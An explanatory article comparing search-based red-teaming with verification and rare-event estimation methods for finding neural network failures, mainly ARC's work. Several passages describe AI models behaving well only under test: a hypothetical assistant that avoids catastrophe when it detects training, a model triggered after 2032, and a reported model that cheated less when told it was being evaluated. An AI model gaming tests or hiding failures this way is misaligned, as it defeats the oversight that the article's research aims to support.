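# When Theoretically Motivated Safety Methods Lose to Search in Experiments

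## What does it mean for a safety method to lose to search?

A neural network can pass every test its developers run and still fail on an input nobody tried. Many safety researchers search for such inputs by attacking the system, then repair the failures they find. Others want conclusions that also cover inputs nobody has found, so they try to prove properties of the system or estimate its failure rate from its inner workings. Search has often done better in experiments, even though the theoretical case for going beyond it is strong.

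Search means any procedure that looks for a concrete input on which a system fails. It can be guided by a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the error), a record of which parts of a program have already run, another AI model, or a person. For example, a program can adjust the pixels of a cat photograph a little at a time until an image classifier labels it a toaster.

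Random sampling is a cruder method in which the tester draws inputs from some distribution, runs the system on them and counts the failures. OpenAI does something close to this before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts with anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and runs the new model on them. OpenAI notes that the industry's usual tests rely on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

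Adversarial training uses search to fix a model's failures. Developers search for inputs the model gets wrong, add them to the training data with the right answers, and train the model again. For example, if a classifier mislabels an altered image of a cat, they add that image with the label "cat".

A worst-case method has a harder job because it has to work even when nobody can find an input on which the system fails. One example is a program that uses a network's weights to compute a limit on the error that any permitted input could cause. It produces a certificate, which is a proof that no input in a stated set causes the failure. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft on a possible collision course, are a standard test case. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft. A certificate for one of them proves that the network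 never issues an advisory that violates the specification for any input in a given range of those five numbers. Simulator tests could not cover every point in that range. Other worst-case methods give an estimate instead of a proof.

### Bounds from two sides

Once a search finds an input that makes the system fail, anyone can run the system on it and confirm that the worst case is at least that bad. An unsuccessful search shows very little, because there may have been nothing to find or the attack may have been weak. A certificate instead proves that the worst case within the stated set is no worse than some limit. But when a verifier, the program that looks for such proofs, fails to produce one, we still don't know whether a failure exists.

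Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 unaltered images, and an attacker may change every pixel by a small fixed amount. Attacks make the classifier mislabel 400 of the images, and a verifier certifies that no allowed change can do so for another 450. For the remaining 150, the attacks fail and the verifier finds no proof.

The researcher who ran the attacks may say that at least 400 images are vulnerable, so at most 60% are robust. She may not say that 60% are robust. Her colleague with the verifier may say that at least 45% are robust, and may not say that the other 55% are vulnerable. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write the two results as one interval. With c for the certified share, a for the share that attacks break, and R for the true robust share:

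c ≤ R ≤ 1 − a, which here gives 0.45 ≤ R ≤ 0.60.

Someone who estimates R at 52% has picked a point inside the interval. Her estimate implies that 70 of the 150 undecided images are robust, but she has proved nothing about any of them. It may still be the most useful of these numbers. It would turn out to be too low if a better verifier certified 80 of the undecided images, which would raise the floor to 53%, and too high if a better attack broke 90 of them, which would lower the ceiling to 51%.

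The size of the gap depends as much on the tools as on the network. Maleki and Adibi measured it on a small network with a single hidden layer that reads handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. A standard attack broke 10% of the images. On the same network, a fast verifier certified 42% and left almost half undecided, while a stronger one certified 88% and left 2% undecided. The stronger verifier needed about five and a half hours per image, so 1,000 images would take one such machine more than seven months.

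As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) recounts, exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with network size on the hardest cases. Most verifiers therefore compute a looser bound instead of an exact answer, and so fail to certify some inputs that are safe.

Where a certificate exists, it holds against every attack in the stated set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing outside that set. For example, a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

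Counterexamples are also easier for a third party to check than proofs that a property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that gives verifiers ten points for proving that a property holds, ten for a counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organisers check the supposed counterexample by running the network on it, although rounding errors made some counterexamples fail on one machine and not on another. The organisers don't yet have an equivalent check for proofs, and they name one as a longer-term goal. In practice, a certificate is therefore often a program's report that a proof exists, which could be wrong if the program has a bug. The winning tool delivered 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and the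 organisers marked none of its answers wrong.

Random sampling gives a weaker, statistical limit. If n independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, provided that the tester sampled from a distribution that resembles real use. A million runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a rate of about three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Sampling can't distinguish between much lower rates. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count will almost always be zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

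### Three ways of losing

A worst-case method can lose to search by finding fewer failures with the same compute. One such test runs two tools on the same program for the same number of machine-hours and counts the bugs each finds. This suits a developer who wants bugs to fix, but a method that only proves the absence of bugs will score zero however good it is. Rankings can depend heavily on what is counted: in the verification competition, SobolBox came last of seven entrants on counterexamples but third on proofs, though third place overstates its performance because the organisers also rejected more of its answers than any other entrant's.

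A safety method can also lose by estimating less accurately how often a system fails, but the choice of accuracy score can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and one method estimates one in ten million while another estimates one in 100,000. Both are off by a factor of ten, so a score based on the squared difference of logarithms treats them alike. The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for an estimate q of a true rate p. It is about 6.7 for the underestimate and 1.4 for the overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared two estimators that work on a model's internal values. The one it proposed had less bias and did better in two of three small models when the score penalised errors in both directions about equally. The older one, which tends to overestimate, could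 come out ahead when the score penalised underestimates heavily. Which of them a safety auditor should prefer depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

The remaining way to lose is to produce a system that performs worse under attack. One team trains a classifier to optimize a provable bound, another uses adversarial training, and a third party attacks both. This comparison is the closest to what users care about, though the measuring tool can still mislead. Maleki and Adibi examined a second digit network, whose training had favoured the weaker verifier. That verifier certified 82% of the images for this network and 42% for the network described above, while the strong verifier certified 88% for each. Attacks succeeded on 12% of the images for the second network and 10% for the first, so the apparent loser was, if anything, slightly more robust.

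A method that loses to search in one way may not lose in another. Wu and Hilton found that search gave better estimates of rare outputs in small language models, but they remained interested in the losing approach because it might be useful in training. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate is essentially adversarial training, while an estimate that doesn't require finding a failing input would allow a new kind of training.

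### Why build a method that does not search?

Mark Xu set out the main argument in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in September 2024 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. Tail risk is the risk from very rare events. Xu's example is a powerful AI engineering assistant that takes a project description and suggests an action. It must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developers also have a catastrophe detector, a second program that has a reasonable chance of recognising such actions. Running the detector on every suggestion in daily use would cost too much, so it can help only during training. The developers want to know the probability that an input from a given distribution leads to a suggestion that sets off the detector.

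The obvious remedy is adversarial training. A red team plays the attacker and searches for project descriptions that lead to catastrophic suggestions, and the developers train the assistant until those descriptions no longer do. Xu describes several ways this can fail. Ordinary users may happen to enter inputs that the red team never considered. Hostile users may have more resources than the red team and search harder. The assistant may also deliberately avoid catastrophic suggestions whenever it detects signs of training.

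Suppose that one project description in 100 million leads to catastrophe. A red team that tries a million random descriptions has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a billion real requests would lead to ten catastrophes on average, even if the mix of descriptions stays the same. If the mix changes, the number can be much higher, because a description that was extremely rare among the test prompts may be routine for a new customer, or for anyone who has read about a trick for getting past the safeguards.

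A system that behaves well only under test is a harder case. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on the centre's work, describes a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. Until 2032 it does exactly what its developers want, then it does something completely different. To expose this by search, a tester has to fake the world of 2032, down to the newspaper articles, and a capable model may spot the inconsistencies. In some cryptographic cases, finding the trigger (the input feature that sets off the hidden failure) is computationally infeasible.

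The evidence on whether present systems behave like this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would have done better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective did, and a false objective moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a result closer to the worry. In a task built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate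 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings, which come from one environment and a couple of days' work, very tentative, and a shortcut is far less serious than a doomsday device. Still, if a model cheats less when told it is being tested, a clean test result is harder to trust.

To show how an analyst could estimate the risk without finding the input, Xu supposes that the detector fires only when an action is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once, and that the analyst has found a feature inside the assistant responsible for each direction. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No search would find such an input, but the analyst can still estimate its probability, provided the features really are independent. If all 20 were always active together, the true rate would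 be one in 100, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

Xu needs only a rough estimate, though, to tell a well-behaved assistant from one that is waiting for a chance to cause a catastrophe. The well-behaved assistant would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. The other would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act, so its rate of catastrophic actions would be tiny but still far higher.

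The Alignment Research Center concedes the proposal's main gaps. Nobody knows how to build the catastrophe detector. The estimate also applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. If the assistant would cause a catastrophe only on one specific input that the red team can neither guess nor include in its distribution, the estimated risk may be accurate for that distribution but useless in practice. The centre's methods also had not beaten importance sampling, a form of search that draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights the results to recover the true probability. In October 2025, Hilton still considered the search-based methods ahead.

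## Why did search win at estimating rare language model outputs?

The main evidence for Hilton's view is an experiment that Wu and Hilton ran at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. Search won partly because gradients could guide it to inputs that triggered the rare outputs, and partly because the losing method assumed that the models' internal values were independent when they weren't. The scoring also helped search by including a correction that raised the scores of searches that had found nothing. When Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark without this correction, the ranking reversed.

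### A benchmark with known answers

The experiment used three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and gives every one of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. It then outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always produces the same output. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input x makes the model M output a chosen target token t:

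Pr[M(x) = t], where x comes from a stated distribution D.

Wu and Hilton wrote eight such distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, three produce snippets of Python code, and others produce English words, Spanish fragments or capital letters. Every input is 21 to 34 tokens long. A program picks each token independently of the others, so an English input is a jumble of common words.

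To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens qualified in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer one, so they used all of them. The estimates are rough for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%, according to Parulekar and Liu.

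Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate, which gives random sampling less than a 1% chance of producing a one-in-ten-million output. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and settled every detail before testing them on the other four. The results were similar on both sets.

### Importance sampling

A small example shows how importance sampling reweights its samples. Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular positions both hold the word "rain", and "rain" has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each. The true probability of the target is then one in a million, so a tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random will almost certainly never see it.

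She switches to a distribution in which "rain" has a 1 in 10 chance at each of the two positions, draws 10,000 inputs from that, and sees the target 98 times. The "rain" pair is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the old one, so she counts each success as 1/10,000 of a hit. Her estimate is 98 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. In general, if p(x) is an input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

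Pr[M(x) = t] ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over those of the n sampled inputs that produce t.

This is correct on average for any new distribution that can still produce every triggering input, but a single run can be far off. Suppose "snow" at both positions also triggers the target, just as often, and the tester doesn't know it. The true probability is now two in a million. Her distribution makes "snow" slightly rarer than before, so in more than 99% of runs she will see no "snow" pair and report about one in a million. In the remaining runs, one "snow" pair pushes her estimate to about 60 times the true value. The method works only if it finds the triggering inputs, so it counts as search.

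Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, adjusts each position separately. It runs a batch of 256 inputs and uses the gradient to work out how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, on average. If sᵢ(xᵢ) is that score for token xᵢ at position i, the new probability is

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

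The temperature T sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores. At T = 1, a score of 4 makes a token about 55 times more likely relative to a token with a score of zero. The sampler draws its next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores, and repeats this for 256 batches. The final estimate is the average of the reweighted estimates from all the batches.

This approach struggles when tokens matter only in combination. For example, a model might output the target only when the last two tokens match, whatever they are, and then no single token raises the logit by much. The other sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, therefore scores the whole input:

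q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on input x.

Nobody can draw from that distribution directly, so the sampler approximates it with a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token likely to raise the logit, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that a long enough walk visits inputs in proportion to q. The sampler discards the first third of the walk and reweights the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They point out that almost any attack could be converted into an estimator this way, as long as someone can compute the ratio p/q.

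### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs and fits a distribution to the model's activations (its internal values) or its logits. It then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target, without looking for an input that produces it.

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simple version, records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit for each input. Suppose the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2. The model outputs the target only when the gap is zero, which is six standard deviations from the average. If the gap follows a bell curve, that happens about once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton actually used a formula shaped like a bell curve's tail, exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap, and a, b, c and ε are fitted to the known answers.

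Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the serious contender. It works in five steps:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs, and each time record the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits.
2. Rescale these numbers so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
3. Find the direction d that leads from the average to the nearest point at which the model would output the target.
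4. Split each recorded vector into a part a that lies along d and a part b at right angles to it.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

Step 5 turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. A sorting trick reduces the compute needed for the count, so running the model in step 1 uses nearly all the compute.

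Suppose the target requires an unusual value of a and an unusual value of b, each of which occurs on about one input in 30,000. If a and b are independent, both unusual values occur together on about one input in 900 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain each unusual value about twice, almost certainly on different inputs. QLD combines every a with every b, finds four or five successes among the 4.3 billion combinations, and correctly estimates the probability at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. But rescaling removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The true probability would be one in 30,000 if the two unusual values always occurred together and zero if they never did, but QLD would still give the same estimate.

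QLD also needs a and b to contribute about equally. Wu and Hilton calculate that an even split requires roughly p^(−1/2) samples for an output with probability p. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD requires p^(−5/9) samples, and if only one part matters, it is no better than random sampling. For a one-in-a-billion output, the three cases require about 32,000, 100,000 and a billion samples.

### The results

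Many of the estimates were exactly zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each estimate x through a correction, ax^c + b, before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution so as to minimise the loss, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. (Gaussian Logit Difference has its own fitted formula instead.) As a baseline, they used the best constant guess, which is about all that random sampling could offer on this budget. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower numbers better:

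| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The methods ranked in the same order under squared error in the log probability, which is easier to interpret. In the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess. The sampler was still far from precise, and on a log scale QLD was somewhat closer to the constant guess than to the sampler.

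The individual results are more mixed than the averages. A sampler did best in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. QLD won only on Spanish fragments in the one-layer model, with 1.56 against 1.64 for the token-gradient sampler. However, QLD beat at least one of the two samplers in ten combinations, so a tester who had picked the wrong sampler there would have done better with QLD. Five of these combinations were in the one-layer model and only two were in the four-layer model.

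Which sampler did better depended on the size of the model. Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens, which the token-gradient sampler can't represent. The results on one input distribution fit this explanation especially well. Each input lists letters with a word for each, such as "A for American R for Return", and ends with a random letter for which the model has to supply the word. To answer from the list, the model has to match that letter with an earlier one. In the one-layer model, the token-gradient sampler did better on these inputs, with a loss of 0.80 against 1.23 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. In the four-layer model, the token-gradient sampler's loss was 2.30, only slightly better than QLD's 2.39, while the Metropolis–Hastings sampler's was 0.55, the lowest in the experiment.

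Some features of the set-up favoured QLD. Wu and Hilton chose the budget so that its square would exceed a billion, which gave QLD a chance over the whole range of probabilities. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post that accompanied the experiment, says that more advanced techniques such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo might have beaten both samplers. The researchers left these techniques out because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. They also expected that tuning the temperatures more carefully would have moderately improved the samplers.

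Other features of the experiments also favoured search. The input tokens were independent, which the token-gradient sampler requires and which made the Metropolis–Hastings sampler much easier to build. The behaviour in question was always a single token, whose logit shows on every input how close the model is to producing it. Real worries, such as a harmful plan that unfolds over many steps, have no such measure. The samplers also used more computation than the nominal budget suggests. Both needed gradients as well as ordinary runs, and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler made 50% more runs than the budget. Both also needed new runs for every target, so the token-gradient sampler needed nearly 17 million runs to cover all 256 targets in a distribution, while QLD covered them with a single set of 65,536.

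More computation didn't make QLD as accurate as the samplers, though. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off. They attribute the remaining error to the false assumption of independence, because an uneven split between a and b would matter less as samples accumulate.

### The same benchmark without the correction

The correction is harder to defend than the budget because it uses the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't have. It also matters most for methods that often return zero, because it replaces every zero with a sensible small number. According to Parulekar and Liu, the samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

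They removed the correction and scored the raw estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. For an estimate q of a true probability p, it is

B = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to q,

with a weight that makes rare and less rare targets count about equally. The small constant ε limits the penalty for a zero. At α = 1.5 the loss treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 it becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the routine that finds QLD's direction, which improved its results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in that part of their code but hadn't expected them to affect anything.

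With the roughly symmetric loss, QLD averaged 67 in the one-layer model, 54 in the two-layer model and 47 in the four-layer model, while the samplers' averages ranged from 225 to 707. QLD beat both samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. If we include the new method that Parulekar and Liu proposed, an activation-based method did best in 23 of the 24, the same number in which a sampler did best in the original experiment.

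These results don't show that search really lost, because the samplers' losses depend heavily on ε, a chosen value that sets the penalty for estimating zero, and fall steeply as ε grows. With α = 2, the token-gradient sampler's average loss in the one-layer model was about 84,000 and QLD's was 7.9, a gap that reflects the penalty more than the methods. A sensible auditor whose search found nothing would report some small probability instead of zero. The original correction did roughly this, but it used the answers to do so. The original scoring favored the samplers too much and the new one probably penalizes them too much, so QLD and search are closer in performance than either scoring suggests.

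The new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 recorded activation vectors and keeps the 40% or so that come closest to producing the target. It then copies those until there are 2,000 again and moves the copies at random, in line with a fitted distribution, without letting any fall below that round's cutoff. It repeats this until the vectors it keeps produce the target. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round, so at about 40% per round, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds. The method was three to seven times slower than the samplers and 300 to 400 times slower than QLD, so they were not compared at equal running time.

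It also depends on a guess about the shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more weight than a bell curve does. On hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, 8% of a small set of test estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With a bell curve, 92% were. They chose the Student-t by tuning on more common outputs, with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which random sampling can check. An auditor could do the same, but would have to assume that the tail keeps its shape far beyond what she can test.

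### Why ARC kept the method that lost

An importance sampler's estimate of the failure rate is zero until it finds an input that causes a failure. If such inputs are too hard to find, as with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, the method won't work no matter how much computation it uses. ARC wanted a method that could handle these cases, and regards QLD as an early proof of concept.

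The other reason is that activation-based estimates might be useful in training, whereas an importance sampler offers only adversarial training. If such an estimate depends smoothly on a model's weights, developers could adjust the weights until the fitted distribution puts almost no probability on the region where the model misbehaves, even if no sampled input ever produced activations there. But if QLD wrongly treats two parts of the activations as independent, training could exploit that mistake to lower the estimate without changing the true failure rate. Wu and Hilton didn't test training of this kind.

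Latent adversarial training already does something similar. It looks for a small change to the model's activations, rather than an input, that makes the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite it. Developers therefore don't need to know which text, if any, would produce those activations. For example, they could make a model robust to an internal state that resembles "the user has given the secret password" without guessing the password. In ARC's framework, this roughly corresponds to assuming that activations in deployment will be the ones already seen plus some random noise. A real trigger that moves the activations much further would violate that assumption. Some of the changed activations may also not correspond to any possible input, and training against those would be wasted effort.

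ARC has since turned to estimators that work from a network's weights without running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that these estimators share features with activation extrapolation.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

Most later work studies longer outputs, often from larger models, and usually measures a different quantity. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input leads a deterministic model to a given output. In normal use, though, a chatbot picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Several papers from 2026 instead fix the prompt and estimate how often the model gives the rare answer.

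*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so testing one answer per request missed a difference in safety between the two models.

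To avoid generating 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling over a model's outputs. They took the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. The altered model often gave harmful answers. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To prevent extreme weights, they also blended the two models and switched back to the original partway through an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

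That comparison only covers rates high enough for plain sampling to measure. With 10,000 answers per request, plain sampling can't confirm a rate much below one in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which it found nothing. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment doesn't show whether those are right.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare outputs without altering the model. They gave TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and estimated how often the next 100 tokens would be extremely hard to read. Their search cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its readability score. It does this with several strengths of preference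 for difficult text and combines the results to estimate the original distribution. For the same number of generated tokens, it reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. The estimates for the rarest values are probably of the right order of magnitude, but they may still change substantially with longer runs. Many of the extreme stories were a syllable repeated dozens of times.

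Readability suits this kind of search because almost every edit changes the score a little, which shows whether the search is getting closer to its target. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours absent from nearly all outputs give no such signal, and that researchers would first have to construct a smoother substitute.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) looks for that signal in the model's activations while the model is still writing. Suppose 100 half-written stories each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them appear to be turning toxic. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy carries 0.0004. It also thins the other 98 stories down to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100 stories. If five of the copies and none of the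 other stories end up toxic, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. In practice, the method repeats this regrouping at several points in each story.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the stories are grouped, though bad grouping makes it noisier. All the text comes from the original model, so testers can reuse the samples if they later change their definition of a toxic story. That may not work with samples from a model steered towards the old definition. But the savings depend on early signs of toxicity in the text or the activations. If neither shows any until a story's last sentence, the method is no more likely to copy that story than a harmless one.

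Extrapolation can also work on this problem. A tester can mix a model with a less safe variant in different proportions, measure the rate of harmful answers in mixtures that produce them often, and extend the trend to the unmixed original. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed fewer samples than importance sampling to distinguish prompts that occasionally produce a harmful answer from prompts that practically never do. So search doesn't always win outside ARC's benchmark. However, the extrapolated estimate may be wrong if the original fails in a different way from the variant. For example, the variant might comply openly with a request that the original answers only when it mistakes the request for fiction. The rates in the mixtures would then provide little information about the original's failure.

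### From one prompt to many

An estimate for one prompt is a surprisingly poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. They estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One rewording raised that rate to 19%.

A developer who wants the overall failure rate has to average over prompts as well as answers. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a 19% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have a one-in-a-million chance. The overall rate is about 1.9 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the rare prompts. A tester who measures 100 random prompts with perfect accuracy has a 90% chance of missing every rare prompt and concluding that the rate is one in a million. Estimators for single prompts don't address this variation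 across prompts, which Wu and Hilton studied.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled it by extrapolating from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number that a model meets in use. As Dorman and colleagues report, they did this for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. The forecast concerns the riskiest prompt among n future ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, then

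Pr[at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance of seeing at least one such prompt passes 50% after about 700 prompts. The hard part is estimating F for risks higher than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues did this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

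They also needed a risk figure for each test prompt. Because sampling took a lot of compute, they used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer, which leaves out every other harmful answer it might give. Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates instead. They split 7,725 rephrased requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the other 70% with good accuracy.

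The forecast relies on the test prompts and future prompts being of the same kind, which a random split guarantees. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, and no test prompt contains it, the risks in the test set provide no evidence that the password exists.

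## Can reading a network's weights beat running it on samples?

If a model reacts to a password, its weights must contain whatever causes the reaction, even if no test prompt includes the password. Since 2025, ARC has worked mainly on mechanistic estimation, which predicts a network's average behaviour by reasoning from its weights. For wide, shallow networks with random weights, ARC's methods beat random sampling by a large margin. For deeper ones, contestants in a public competition did better with improved forms of sampling. ARC's experiments didn't include a search method, so they don't show whether reading the weights would beat search.

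### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 ARC post by Eric Neyman and colleagues, explains the aim with an example similar to Xu's. Suppose a catastrophe detector fires only when a model's output meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The detector then fires on one input in 10¹⁸, so a tester who draws inputs at random would need around 10¹⁸ of them to see it fire. An analyst who knows about the three conditions can estimate how often each one holds, using about a million runs per condition, and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs in total.

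A million runs would show each condition only about once, so a careful analyst would want ten or a hundred times more, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. Like QLD, her estimate assumes independence. Her samples couldn't rule out a weak dependence that made all three conditions coincide once in 10¹² inputs, a million times more often than she estimated, so she has to establish independence from the structure of the network.

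The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Suppose a tester can afford N random runs. She wants to know the average output of a network M over random inputs x, in a situation c that is itself random. According to the principle, there is an estimator G that takes no longer than about N runs, uses a short explanation of the network's structure, and satisfies

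average over c of (G − true average)² ≤ (1/N) · average over c of the variance of M's output.

The right-hand side is the squared error that N random runs would give. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. If there were only one number to estimate, the explanation could simply contain that number. Including the situation c prevents this, because the explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible situation.

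The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour you have seen. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, about a million in all, and a first look at the weights suggests an average output of zero. The analyst then runs 100 inputs, and each outputs 1. Sampling would put the average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/1,048,576, because the analyst hasn't yet found anything in the weights that connects those 100 inputs with the rest.

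That estimate would be badly wrong if the network always output 1. ARC is betting that such a regularity always has a short explanation, and that the estimator will get the right answer once it has that explanation. This approach is attractive for safety because it doesn't assume a model will behave well on untested inputs just because it behaved well on the tested ones.

Some facts about a network have no explanation beyond the numbers. ARC gives the example of a circuit whose output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. An explanation can specify which 10 bits matter, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If there is time to try only 512, its estimate will be only somewhat better than one from 512 random runs. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on trained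 networks because they have far more structure.

The method also needs a way to find the explanation. ARC proposes a second program that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds. This program would take about as long to run as the training itself, roughly doubling the total computation. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people, since only the estimator has to use it.

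### Cumulant propagation step by step

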